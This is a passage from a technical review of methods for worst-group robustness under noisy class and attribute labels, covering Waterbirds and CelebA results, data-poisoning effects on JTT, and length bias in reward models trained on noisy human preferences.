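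Methods that retrain only the last layer have the same problem. SELF retrains that layer on the misclassified examples with the highest losses, which are the ones most likely to be mislabelled. In tests by Stromberg and colleagues, SELF's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 92.8% to 7.6% at 10% noise. RAD, which was designed for wrong attribute labels, gives misclassified examples more weight but keeps the rest of the data. Its worst-group accuracy fell more slowly, from 91.2% to 79.3% at 10% noise and 19.5% at 30%.

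The damage depends on the dataset. AFR, which weights examples by their loss when it retrains the last layer, dropped from 88.3% to 52.9% on Waterbirds at 30% noise but only from 66.2% to 63.3% on CivilComments. Jo and colleagues explain that the weights selected using the validation set were almost equal on the noisy comments, so AFR hardly used the loss. It still balanced the two classes, which helps on CivilComments because the main imbalance there is that few comments are toxic.

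### A proof about poisoned examples

Research on data poisoning, where an attacker adds harmful examples to the training set, has found the same confusion. In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Kaya and colleagues (2024) tested JTT on Waterbirds under several attacks. The attack closest to ordinary label noise added copies of majority images with flipped labels, equal to 2% of the training set. JTT's error set included 98.2% of these copies, along with 94.6% of the waterbirds on land and 4.8% of the majority images. Worst-group accuracy was 61.6%, compared with 82.3% when the researchers stopped JTT from repeating the poisoned images.

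Their theorem gives conditions under which this has to happen. It concerns a problem with two classes and two attribute values, in which the attacker takes examples from the group that the first model finds easiest and flips their labels. Let μ_p be the average probability that the model gives to the recorded label of a poisoned example, and μ_c the same average for some group of correctly labelled examples. The theorem assumes that the two probabilities are independent and have the same standard deviation σ. If

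σ ≤ ((μ_c − μ_p)/2) · √(1/√(1 − ε) − 1),

then a random correctly labelled example has a lower loss than a random poisoned one with a probability above 1 − ε. A threshold that selects high-loss examples will therefore usually take the poisoned ones first, even when the other group is a minority.

The result is narrower than it sounds. With μ_c = 0.4, μ_p = 0.05 and ε = 10%, the condition requires σ to be at most 0.04, so the model's probabilities could hardly vary within a group. The paper also comes close to assuming its claim that μ_p is below μ_c for every correctly labelled group. It assumes that the model is more confident about its easiest group than about any set of flipped examples, which is equivalent when there are two classes. Finally, the theorem rules out only a single threshold, which is what JTT uses. If the poisoned examples had the highest losses, a method could use a second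 threshold to discard them and keep the examples with the next highest losses. That threshold would have to lie between the two kinds of example, and the recorded labels don't show where that is.

Defences against poisoning often remove examples that look unusual, so they discard minority examples along with poisoned ones. On a tenth of CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 40.5% with a defence called EPIc, and 54.8% when the researchers stopped EPIc from removing examples in the smallest group. Combining EPIc with JTT did not solve the problem, because EPIc left too many poisoned images if it stopped early and removed the minority images as well if it ran for longer.

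### Selecting by uncertainty

Oh and colleagues' method, END (entropy-based debiasing), selects examples by the model's uncertainty instead of its loss. If the model gives two classes probabilities p₁ and p₂, its uncertainty is the entropy, −p₁ log p₁ − p₂ log p₂. Unlike the loss, the entropy doesn't depend on the recorded label.

Suppose an image clearly shows a waterbird on water but is mislabelled as a landbird, and the model gives it a 98% chance of being a waterbird. Its loss is 3.9, but the entropy of the prediction is only 0.10. A correctly labelled waterbird on land, to which the model gives a 40% chance of being a waterbird, has a loss of 0.92 and an entropy of 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69. Selecting the examples with the highest loss would pick the mislabelled image first, while selecting those with the highest entropy would pick the minority image first.

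For a linear model with many binary features and an error rate η below 50%, Oh and colleagues prove that the examples with the highest entropy are almost all atypical of their true class. The share of wrong labels among these examples is at most η, while among high-loss examples it is above η. They define "atypical" using every feature correlated with the class, whether it belongs to the bird or the background, so the theorem doesn't distinguish a waterbird on land from an odd-looking waterbird on water.

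Neural networks also violate the conditions of the theorem in two ways. They memorise wrong labels, which makes them uncertain about mislabelled examples during training, and they can be confidently wrong about minority examples. END addresses both problems when it trains its first model:

1. The loss is the mean absolute error, 2 − 2p, where p is the probability given to the recorded label. At p = 2%, the usual logistic loss pushes the model towards the recorded label 25 times as strongly, so wrong labels that contradict a confident prediction have little effect here.
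2. A penalty on low entropy discourages overconfidence.
3. Random noise in the training steps produces several versions of the model, and END averages their predictions to get a more reliable estimate of uncertainty.

END then fits a gamma distribution to the entropies, selects the examples in its upper tail and repeats them in the training data for an ordinary second model. Like JTT, it uses attribute labels only for validation.

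When 30% of the training labels were flipped, END's worst-group accuracy fell from 82.8% to 81.8% on Waterbirds and from 82.6% to 77.8% on CelebA. At most 30% of the images it selected from Waterbirds came from minority groups, though these groups make up only 5% of the data. With correct labels, the best alternatives are more accurate than END, reaching about 90% on both datasets.

Oh and colleagues also tested END on real measurement errors, in a task that predicts how strongly drugs bind to proteins. On one dataset, the worst-group squared error was 0.79 for END, 0.86 for ordinary training and 1.20 for a method that repeated the high-loss examples. The gap between END and ordinary training is smaller than the variation of 0.14 reported for ordinary training, but repeating high-loss examples more clearly did harm. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues suspect that several methods based on uncertainty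 or on disagreement between models would also amplify poisoned examples, because these are hard to learn too, but they did not test END.

### Correcting labels by a vote of neighbours

The method of Stromberg and colleagues, kNN-RAD, corrects the labels before it looks for minority examples. It has three steps:

1. Find the k nearest neighbours of each image, according to the features that a trained network computes from it.
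2. Replace the image's label with the most common label among those neighbours.
3. Run RAD on the corrected data. This fits a strongly regularised last layer, gives more weight to the examples that it misclassifies and fits a second last layer.

The vote works if the neighbours belong to the same true class and their errors are random. If 30% of labels are wrong, a vote among five neighbours gives the wrong answer 16% of the time, and a vote among 51 does so less than 0.2% of the time. A theoretical bound that the paper cites suggests increasing the number of neighbours, k, with the square of η/(1 − 2η) when the classes don't overlap, where η is the fraction of wrong labels. By that rule, 30% noise would require 36 times as many neighbours as 10% noise. But a larger k also brings in less similar images. On Colored MNIST, where each class forms several separate clusters, too many neighbours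 made the correction worse.

The vote raised RAD's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 19.5% to 86.9% at 30% label noise, using features learned from correct labels. The method needs no attribute labels in training, but Stromberg and colleagues chose its settings on a validation set with correct class labels.

### Weighting examples by their effect on a target set

Researchers can use a small set of reliable examples to measure directly whether a training example helps. *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (Qiao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a target set with correct class labels and group labels. Its method, GSR, uses this set to choose the weights of other examples, which need no group labels, and does not train on the set itself.

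GSR first sets aside 10% of the training data and trains a network on the rest in the ordinary way. It then freezes every layer except the last and repeats the following steps 50 to 100 times:

1. Fit the last layer to the held-out examples with their current weights, which start out equal.
2. Estimate how a small increase in each example's weight would change the loss on each group in the target set, and combine the estimates, with more emphasis on groups with high losses.
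3. Lower the weight if the loss would rise and raise it if the loss would fall. Negative weights become zero.

Step 2 uses an influence function. For held-out example i, with last-layer parameters ψ,

influence of i = −∇L_target(ψ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓᵢ(ψ).

The gradients ∇L_target and ∇ℓᵢ describe how the target loss and the example's own loss change with the parameters. If reducing one loss also reduces the other, the influence is usually negative and the example gains weight. Training on a mislabelled image tends to increase the target loss, so the image loses weight. The Hessian, H, describes the curvature of the weighted training loss. Without it, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 92.9% to 87.5%. Training only the last layer keeps the calculation manageable, since the Hessian of a full ResNet-50 would take about two petabytes of memory.

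Qiao and colleagues flipped up to 40% of the labels in the held-out 10% of the training data, and worst-group accuracy fell only slightly. Almost all of the mislabelled minority images ended up with weights near zero. But they did not flip labels in the other 90%, so the network learned its features from correct labels. The target and validation labels were also correct.

The Waterbirds test also gave GSR more clean data than it needed, with 600 images in the target set and only 479 in the noisy held-out set. In the same paper, retraining the last layer directly on group-balanced validation data also scores 92.9%, and label errors in the held-out set can't affect that method. GSR has a clearer advantage on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, where it scores 78.5% and direct retraining scores 74.7%, but that test used correct labels.

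### Weighting by optimal transport

Jo and colleagues' method, POTER, compares the training data with a reference set of correctly labelled images from known groups. The standard version uses minority images from the Waterbirds validation set, 133 of waterbirds on land and 466 of landbirds on water. It compares training images labelled as waterbirds with the reference waterbirds, and those labelled as landbirds with the reference landbirds.

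The comparison uses optimal transport, the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. Within each class, the training images share a total mass of 1, and so do the reference images. A transport plan π sends an amount π_ij from training image i to reference image j, at a cost that depends on how different their features φ are:

T = min_π Σ_ij π_ij · ‖φ(xᵢ) − φ(x′_j)‖².

The solution also gives each training image a number, fᵢ, called its dual potential, which measures how much the total cost would rise if that image had slightly more mass. An image that resembles the reference set has a low potential, unless too many similar training images are competing for the same reference images. POTER turns the potentials into weights,

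wᵢ ∝ exp(−fᵢ/τ),

where a smaller τ makes the weights less equal. It then gives both classes the same total weight, caps the largest weights and trains one ordinary model on the weighted data. The features used for the comparison come from a network pretrained on ImageNet, so the wrong labels can't affect them.

A typical image of a waterbird on water gets a low weight because its background differs from those in the reference set. An image of a landbird on land that is mislabelled as a waterbird has the right background but the wrong bird, and Jo and colleagues found that its features are also far from those of the reference images. With correct labels, the average weight was 10.2 for waterbirds on land and 1.9 for waterbirds on water. Without reweighting, every image would have a weight of 1.

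Worst-group accuracy depends on the competition for reference images. It fell from 90.9% to 76.7% when the researchers replaced optimal transport with the distance to the nearest reference images. Each distance is calculated separately, so thousands of similar majority images can all be fairly close to the same few reference images and keep substantial weights.

The next table gives worst-group accuracy when every label has the same chance of being flipped. The JTT and END figures come from Oh and colleagues.

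| Method | Waterbirds, no flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | CelebA, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | 84.6% | 56.5% | 6.0% | 2.7% | 15.1% |
| AFR | 88.3% | 58.7% | 61.2% | 52.9% | 58.8% |
| END | 82.8% | 84.2% | 83.2% | 81.8% | 77.8% |
| kNN-RAD, features from correct labels | 90.9% | 90.7% | 89.9% | 86.9% | 79.5% |
| kNN-RAD, noise throughout training | 91.0% | 82.4% | 74.7% | 68.9% | 70.2% |
| POTER | 90.9% | 89.4% | 87.9% | 85.3% | 78.2% |

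POTER is the most accurate method on Waterbirds when the noise affects the whole training process. On CelebA, it leads END by less than two points at 20% noise and by too little to be meaningful at 30%. On CivilComments at 30% noise, POTER, AFR and kNN-RAD all score about 63%.

### When the errors are all in the minority groups

Errors confined to minority groups are a different problem. If a landbird on water is mislabelled as a waterbird, its label matches its background, so a model that uses the shortcut has a low loss on it. High-loss selection would miss these errors but could still find the minority images with correct labels. Jo and colleagues give no results for JTT or END under this kind of noise, but they compare kNN-RAD with POTER. They corrupted the labels of both minority groups in Waterbirds, but only those of blond men in CelebA.

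| Wrong labels in the minority groups | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, kNN-RAD | 88.1% | 77.5% | 72.6% | 52.9% | 17.9% | 7.5% |
| Waterbirds, POTER | 90.0% | 89.0% | 86.4% | 84.8% | 82.4% | 78.3% |
| CelebA, kNN-RAD | 79.4% | 76.9% | 73.3% | 70.4% | 73.0% | 63.7% |
| CelebA, POTER | 90.6% | 88.0% | 87.6% | 87.2% | 87.2% | 84.8% |

The neighbour vote fails because it works only if most labels near an image are right. Suppose all 51 neighbours of a waterbird on land are also waterbirds on land. If 40% of their labels are wrong, the vote gives the wrong answer about 7% of the time. If 60% are wrong, the vote is wrong about 93% of the time, so using it to correct labels replaces most of the correct ones with wrong ones. Adding neighbours helps when fewer than half of the labels are wrong, but makes the result worse when more than half are.

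In Waterbirds, kNN-RAD's accuracy falls well before that point, probably because some neighbours come from other groups. The training set has only 56 waterbirds on land, and landbirds on land share their background. If half of a waterbird's neighbours were correctly labelled landbirds, a single wrong label among the rest would make landbird the majority label. Jo and colleagues used the settings described in the original paper. A value of k chosen for this kind of noise might have delayed the fall, but it could not have prevented it once most of the labels in a group were wrong.

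With 60% of the minority labels flipped in Waterbirds, the shortcut, background, matches 4,699 of the 4,795 recorded labels, while the bird's true class matches 4,651. A developer who compared a background classifier with a bird classifier on data with the same errors would therefore prefer the background classifier. More data of this kind would only confirm the wrong choice, so the developer needs some examples with labels from a more reliable source.

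POTER's reference set provides them. POTER also detects this kind of noise relatively easily. It compares a landbird on water recorded as a waterbird with waterbirds on land, so both the bird and the background differ. Symmetric noise mostly produces mislabelled majority images, which are harder to detect because they share their background with the reference images. Even so, only about 22 of the 56 waterbirds on land still have the right label at 60% noise, and POTER can't add examples that the training set lacks.

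### How good the reference set has to be

Jo and colleagues tested smaller and less reliable reference sets on Waterbirds, with correct training labels. Cutting the set from 599 images to about 60, which would include around 13 waterbirds on land, lowered worst-group accuracy only from 90.9% to 89.8%. But the full validation set was still available for choosing the settings, so the whole method used far more than 60 labelled images.

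Errors in the reference labels did more harm. Worst-group accuracy was 87.9% with 10% of them flipped, 85.7% with 20% and 82.5% with 30%. At 30%, about 60% of the reference images labelled "waterbird" were landbirds. It is encouraging that the result was still usable, but the training labels were all correct, so POTER still had reliable information about the classes. None of these tests combined a poor reference set with noisy training labels, as would happen if the same annotators had labelled both.

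POTER also reached 89.3% without any group labels, using the whole validation set as the reference and average accuracy to choose the settings. That validation set is already balanced between the two backgrounds, which makes the result less surprising. Jo and colleagues leave open what happens when a group is missing from the validation set.

The reference set also depended on the type of noise. It contained only minority images when the errors were in minority groups, but equal numbers of majority and minority images from each class when the noise was symmetric. A developer who doesn't know where the errors are would have to choose between the two versions, for example by comparing their worst-group accuracy on correctly labelled validation data.

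A clean reference set could also serve as training data. The Waterbirds reference set contains 133 waterbirds on land, six times as many as the training set has with correct labels when 60% of the minority labels are wrong. The most useful missing comparison is therefore with a network that is trained on the noisy labels and then has its last layer refitted to the clean reference images. If that network matched POTER's 78.3%, the weights would add little in the setting where they appear to help most.

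## Errors in the auxiliary labels

Attribute noise puts images in the wrong group but leaves their class labels correct. For example, a waterbird on water may be recorded as a waterbird on land. This places the image in the small group meant to discourage the model from using the background to predict the bird, even though the background predicts this bird correctly. Balancing the groups then gives the image more weight in training.

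### How attribute errors undo balancing

Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, the paper that introduced RAD, analyse what happens to group upweighting and downsampling when each attribute label flips with probability p. They assume two equally common classes and two minority groups, each with a share π₀ of the data. The recorded share of each minority group is then

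π_rec = (1 − p)π₀ + p(½ − π₀),

where the second term comes from majority images with a flipped attribute. Downsampling makes every recorded group a quarter of the balanced set. The share of that set that really belongs to a given minority group is

π_bal = (1 − p)π₀ / (4π_rec) + pπ₀ / (4(½ − π_rec)).

Suppose the minority group makes up 2% of the data and 5% of the attribute labels are wrong. The group labeled as the minority then makes up 4.3% of the data, with 1.9 points from real minority images and 2.4 points from mislabeled majority images. After balancing, the real minority group makes up 11% of the set instead of the intended 25%.

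Their Theorem 3.7 describes the effect on accuracy for a linear classifier trained with squared loss on unlimited data. Upweighting and downsampling have the same worst-group accuracy, which falls steadily as p rises and reaches the level of ordinary training at p = ½. The theorem assumes that each group is a symmetric cloud of points with the same spread, and that changing the attribute shifts both classes equally, in a direction unrelated to the difference between them. If a is the distance between the classes and b the distance between the attribute values, both in standard deviations, the worst-group accuracy is

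Φ( (a² − c·b²) / (2√(a² + c²b²)) ), with c = (1 − 4π_bal) / (1 + 2π_bal(1 − 2π_bal)b²).

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the groups, and c measures how much the classifier relies on the attribute. The next table applies these formulas to normally distributed groups with π₀ = 2% and a = b = 4.

| Wrong attributes | Real minority group's share after balancing | Worst-group accuracy |
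|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 97.7% |
| 1% | 20% | 97.2% |
| 5% | 11% | 95.4% |
| 10% | 7% | 92.8% |
| 20% | 4% | 86.9% |
| 50% | 2% | 77.3% |

Accuracy falls more slowly than group balance as label errors increase. With 5% of the attribute labels wrong, the minority group has less than half of its intended share, but accuracy drops by only 2.3 points.

### Inferring the minority examples instead

RAD avoids attribute errors by not using attribute labels in training. Like kNN-RAD, it gives more weight to the examples that a strongly regularised last layer misclassifies, then fits a new last layer. The regularisation is an ℓ₁ penalty, which sets most of the coefficients to zero. On unbalanced data, the few features with nonzero coefficients should be the spurious ones, so the misclassified examples should mostly be minority examples.

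The type of penalty used to find these examples matters a lot on some datasets. Replacing it with an ordinary ℓ₂ penalty lowered worst-group accuracy from 83.5% to 68.4% on CelebA and from 81.6% to 51.2% on CivilComments.

Stromberg and colleagues compared RAD with group balancing while flipping attribute labels in the retraining data. The table gives worst-group accuracy. Like RAD, the methods in the last two columns use no attribute labels in training, so the errors can't affect them.

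| Dataset | Group upweighting, no errors | 5% | 10% | 20% | RAD | Class upweighting | No balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 86.1% | 82.6% | 82.4% | 78.7% | 83.5% | 73.9% | 44.3% |
| MultiNLI | 74.3% | 69.2% | 66.2% | 65.9% | 68.5% | 65.1% | 65.4% |
| Colored MNIST | 95.2% | 94.6% | 94.0% | 93.1% | 94.1% | 91.9% | 91.8% |
| Waterbirds | 90.9% | 91.0% | 91.0% | 90.9% | 92.5% | 91.4% | 87.4% |
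| CivilComments | 81.1% | 81.0% | 80.9% | 80.7% | 81.6% | 81.5% | 58.6% |

The paper's main claim is that RAD beats methods that rely on annotations when those annotations have as little as 5% noise. At 5% noise, RAD beat only group upweighting on CelebA, where group downsampling led with 84.1%, and only group downsampling on MultiNLI, where group upweighting led. It beat both methods on these datasets from 10% noise onwards, and on Colored MNIST from 15%. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, RAD was ahead even without errors, but attribute noise has little effect on those datasets. The Waterbirds retraining data have equal numbers of each class on both backgrounds, so flipping the attribute leaves the group sizes unchanged.

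The theorem underestimates how well group balancing would do on CelebA with random attribute labels. The class labels would still be correct, so group balancing would still balance the classes. Its performance should therefore fall towards that of class upweighting (73.9%), not that of training with no balancing (44.3%). The theorem doesn't distinguish the two because its classes are equally common. On MultiNLI, where balancing the classes makes little difference, 10% noise already removes most of the benefit of knowing the attribute.

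RAD still needs some reliable attribute labels, because Stromberg and colleagues used a clean validation set to choose its settings. Its robustness to attribute errors also has a drawback, because RAD gives extra weight to examples with wrong class labels.

### Group probabilities instead of group labels

Many developers predict the attribute with a model because recording it by hand is expensive. These predictions can be poor for minority groups, where accuracy matters most. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* examined groups inferred by SpRAy, which clusters explanations of a model's predictions. In the worst case, only 20% of the attribute labels in an inferred minority group were correct. Correction methods usually worked less well with the inferred labels than with true ones.

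A predictor may at least be uncertain about the examples that it gets wrong. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, use this uncertainty in a version of Group DRO called PG-DRO. If a landbird stands in a marsh and the predictor gives the background a 60% chance of being water, the image counts as 0.6 of a landbird on water and 0.4 of a landbird on land. Let q_ig be the probability that example i belongs to group g, and n_g the sum of these probabilities over all the examples. PG-DRO minimises

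max_g [ (1/n_g) Σᵢ q_ig · ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + C/√n_g ].

The last term, whose strength is set by C, gives small groups more weight in training because overfitting is more likely there. If every probability is 0 or 1, the objective reduces to Group DRO with the same adjustment for group size.

To isolate the benefit, Ghosal and Li trained models on hard and soft labels from the same kind of predictor. The figures are worst-group accuracy.

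| How the predictor learned the attribute | Waterbirds, hard | Waterbirds, soft | CelebA, hard | CelebA, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, whole validation set | 88.0% | 91.0% | 88.6% | 90.0% |
| Supervised, 5% of validation set | 87.5% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 89.4% |
| Semi-supervised, whole validation set | 89.0% | 91.0% | 89.8% | 89.8% |
| Semi-supervised, 5% of validation set | 87.1% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 87.8% |
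| Zero-shot, no group labels | 87.6% | 89.4% | 87.8% | 88.8% |

Soft labels did better than hard labels in nine of the ten comparisons, by up to three points, and equally well in the other. With the whole validation set, they matched Group DRO trained on the recorded attributes, which scored 90.7% on Waterbirds and 88.7% on CelebA. The gain was larger in a simulation with 4,000 points and a predictor trained on only 100 of them, where soft labels raised worst-group accuracy from 82.8% to 90.8%.

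These experiments test uncertain predictions rather than annotators' mistakes. Soft labels can't help when the predictor is confidently wrong. Knowing that 10% of the recorded attributes are wrong isn't enough either, because that gives every example in a recorded group the same probability. Soft labels can help only if the image shows which recorded attributes are doubtful.

Predictions based on a few hand-labelled examples can also remain useful when some of those labels are wrong. *SpurCon* (2026) works on medical images. It averages about 20 labelled examples per attribute value into a prototype and uses the prototypes to label the rest. Errors in the hand-labelled examples lowered worst-group accuracy less than errors in the final labels, presumably because averaging dilutes them. The method beat its baseline even with 20% of the expert labels wrong. *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious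 Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (2026) uses a reference set to correct the scores of image-and-text models. Its results on Waterbirds likewise changed only slightly when up to 15% of the group labels in the reference set were wrong.

### Penalties and fairness constraints

Random errors in the attribute labels weaken the MMD penalty, but they don't make it suppress the true signal as wrong class labels did. Among waterbirds, the images labeled as land and those labeled as water each contain a mixture of both backgrounds. If a share s of the images labeled as land and a share t of those labeled as water have the wrong attribute, the measured difference between the two groups' representations is 1 − s − t times the real difference between land and water images. For a predictor that uses only the bird, the real difference is zero, so the penalty is still zero.

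Label errors can weaken the penalty severely, though. If 90% of waterbirds appear on water and 10% of the attribute labels are wrong, half of the waterbirds recorded on land are really on water. The measured MMD is then 49% of its real value, and the squared MMD used in the training objective is 24% of its real value. With 20% of the labels wrong, the squared MMD falls to 8%. A stronger penalty can compensate, but a model that passes a test for dependence may still depend on the background.

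This argument holds only if the labeling errors are unrelated to the bird's appearance. If annotators guess an unclear background from the bird, marking water for gulls and land for herons, the attribute label carries information about the bird. The penalty then discourages the model from using a useful feature.

Fairness constraints have a similar weakness. In *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020) prove that if a model satisfies a constraint on the recorded groups, it can violate the constraint on a true group by at most the total variation distance between that group and the matching recorded group. This distance is the largest difference between the two groups in the probability of any event. If the two groups are the same size, it is at most the share of the true group's members who are recorded elsewhere. With 10% of them misrecorded,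 the model could violate a constraint on the rate of positive predictions by at most 10 percentage points.

Small groups often fail to meet the condition on size. If a group makes up 10% of the population and 10% of all attribute labels are flipped, the recorded group grows to 18% of the population, and half of its members are mislabeled. The guarantee then allows a violation of up to 50 percentage points.

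### Not knowing which attribute is spurious

A perfectly recorded attribute is still the wrong one to remove if it really determines the class. Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma (2023), in *Causal Effect Regularization*, try to avoid an all-or-nothing decision about this. Their method, AutoACER, first estimates each attribute's causal effect on the label,

TE_a = P(Y = 1 | do(a = 1)) − P(Y = 1 | do(a = 0)),

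where "do" means that someone sets the attribute instead of merely observing it. It then trains the classifier with a penalty on

[(change in the prediction when a changes) − TE_a]².

An attribute that doesn't affect the label shouldn't affect the prediction, but one that strongly affects the label still can.

Kumar and colleagues prove that estimates of the attributes' effects need not be accurate for a linear classifier whose features separate cleanly into causal and spurious ones. With one attribute of each kind and a strong enough penalty, the best classifier does not use the spurious attribute as long as its estimated effect is smaller than the causal one's. For example, estimating the spurious attribute's effect as 0.3 instead of zero would do no harm if the causal attribute's estimate were 0.5. With more attributes, the causal estimates must exceed the spurious ones by a margin that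 depends on the classifier's weights.

However, the proof uses a penalty that shrinks the weight on each attribute in proportion to 1/|TE_a|, while the method's penalty pulls the classifier towards the estimated effect. If the estimate for a spurious attribute is 0.3, the method's penalty is lowest when changing that attribute changes the prediction by 0.3.

Estimates also get worse as the spurious correlation gets stronger. The table shows the estimated effect of a spurious attribute according to how often it matches the variable it is correlated with. The true effect is zero in the first three rows and presumably in the fourth.

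| Dataset | Matches 50% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text, common cause recorded | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Synthetic text, common cause not recorded | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Rotated MNIST digits | −0.01 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Sentiment of tweets, author's race | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.37 |

Despite these errors, changing the spurious attribute affected AutoACER's predictions less than those of an ordinarily trained model, and AutoACER's accuracy was similar or better. An earlier method, which classifies each attribute as spurious or not, failed to identify the spurious attribute in the synthetic text at high correlations and in the digits at every correlation. When it missed the attribute, it gave no protection against the spurious correlation.

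AutoACER has no guarantee for anti-causal data, where the class produces the image, as in the bird and X-ray examples. Editing the beak or the background in a picture of a bird doesn't change the bird's species. Every attribute therefore has a true effect of zero on the class, so the effects can't separate useful features from shortcuts. Zheng and Makar designed their tests for anti-causal data.

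### Pairs of examples instead of attribute labels

Developers can also describe a shortcut without naming the attribute involved, by providing pairs of examples that differ in that attribute but should receive the same prediction, such as X-rays of one patient from two machines. *From Invariant Representations to Invariant Data* (Bai, Ji and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for imperfect pairs called Noisy Counterfactual Matching (NCM).

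For a linear classifier with weights θ, two examples get the same score if θ is perpendicular to the difference between them. Requiring this for every imperfect pair would also remove useful features, since the patient may have moved between the scans. NCM therefore finds the r directions in which the pairs differ most, using a singular value decomposition, and makes θ perpendicular only to those. For logistic regression, Bai and colleagues prove that

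test loss ≤ training loss + ‖θ‖ · [ 2√λ₁ · ‖ε‖ / (σ_r − σ_{r+1}) + √λ_{r+1} ],

for r up to the number of spurious directions. Here ε contains the errors in the pairs, λ₁ is the size of the largest spurious shift at test time, and λ_{r+1} is the size of the largest shift that r directions can't cover. The difference σ_r − σ_{r+1} measures how clearly the chosen directions stand out in perfect pairs. The bound requires pairs that cover every spurious direction and have errors that are small compared with this difference. In a simulation with 20 spurious directions, 20 perfect pairs were enough to match a model trained on the test distribution.

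The experiments on real images show the effect of bad pairs. Bai and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features from CLIP, a pretrained image-and-text model.

| Pairs used by NCM | Waterbirds, worst group | Colored MNIST, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 78.1% | 9.3% |
| Constructed counterfactual pairs | 81.2% | 69.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | 52.1% | 64.9% |
| Random | 26.9% | 17.6% |

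Good pairs improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by three points, but pairing nearest neighbours lowered it by 26 points and pairing photographs at random lowered it by 51. Two random photographs differ in their birds as well as their backgrounds, so training the classifier to make the same prediction for both teaches it to ignore the birds. Bad pairs can therefore be much worse than no pairs, whereas random errors in attribute labels only reduce the benefit of balancing.

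### Attribute errors compared with class errors

A wrong attribute distorts the group weights as a wrong class label does. If the classes are equally common, the background matches the class in 90% of images, and 10% of the attributes are wrong, then waterbirds make up 74% of the weighted images on water. The share is the same when 10% of the class labels are wrong instead.

When only the attributes are wrong, every image still has the correct class label, so a model that recognises all the birds can reach zero loss in every recorded group. If class labels are wrong, it can do so only by learning wrong answers. In experiments that trained the whole network, flipping 10% of CelebA's class labels lowered Group DRO's worst-group accuracy by 22 points. Replacing the recorded attributes with hard predictions made almost no difference in Ghosal and Li's tests (88.6% against 88.7%), though their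 predictor may have been wrong less than 10% of the time.

When only the last layer is retrained, attribute errors can do more harm than class-label errors. In the two papers by Stromberg and colleagues, group upweighting on CelebA scored 82.4% with 10% of the attributes wrong and 84.6% with 10% of the class labels wrong. At 20%, the scores were 78.7% and 82.7%. Unclear images may explain the difference. If a bird on water could equally well be a waterbird or a landbird, weighting correct class labels by wrong attributes gives it a 74% chance of being a waterbird, so the model follows the background. With symmetric class errors, the weighted labels for such a bird are evenly split, so the background doesn't decide the answer. With good features and enough data, the last layer can average out random class errors, but more data with the same rate of attribute errors would leave the groups just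 as unbalanced.

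## Language models: known shortcuts in text and noisy human preferences

A program can automatically produce some auxiliary labels for text without error, such as an answer's word count or whether it contains a particular flattering phrase. The class labels are less reliable, especially when they record which of two answers a person preferred. Developers train a reward model on these preferences, then use reinforcement learning to train a language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

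A reward model gives a score r(x, y) to an answer y to a prompt x. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, a person prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ is the logistic function. A lead of one point therefore means a 73% chance. Training minimises

−log σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected)).

Predicting human preferences is a classification problem in which the class is the better answer, the observed label is the annotator's choice, and the attribute can be which answer is longer. In the test data of *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), people chose the longer answer in 66% of pairs. An ordinary reward model agreed with them in 86.8% of those pairs, but in only 39.3% of the pairs where they chose the shorter answer.

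### How often people agree

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites 63% agreement between researchers and annotators for HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences from the AI company Anthropic. In Wu's own experiment, 50 crowd workers agreed with the recorded choices 56.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

If two people make errors independently and at the same rate, 63% agreement means each picks the worse answer about 25% of the time. Wu infers an error rate of 10–15%, but at that rate two people would agree on 75–82% of pairs. Some disagreements aren't errors, since people want different things from an answer, but a reward model with a single score can't represent those differences.

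People also disagree with their own earlier judgments. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember about a user, had ten participants judge the same pairs of answers again after three days. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Asking annotators to explain their choices may not reveal this inconsistency. When Wu showed workers the answer they had rejected and told them it was their choice, they noticed the switch only 9% of the time.

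### What swapped preferences do to a reward model

Wu swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of the HH-RLHF training pairs and trained ordinary reward models on the resulting data. The table shows results for the smaller of two models, which has 86 million parameters.

| Preferences swapped | 0 | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost, percentage points | – | 0.9 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 17.4 |
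| Correlation between length and reward | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

Accuracy barely falls at first, as in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024), where it held up until 30–40% of the preferences were wrong. Meanwhile, the scores follow length more closely. The rise up to 30% fits Qiao and Low's argument that wrong labels push a model towards the shortcut when training data are limited.

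The result at 50% complicates this explanation. The linear correlation drops there because the scores shrink towards zero, but the rank correlation is 0.39, so the model still tends to rank longer answers higher. It can't have learned this from its training labels, which were pure noise, so part of the effect may come from the network itself.

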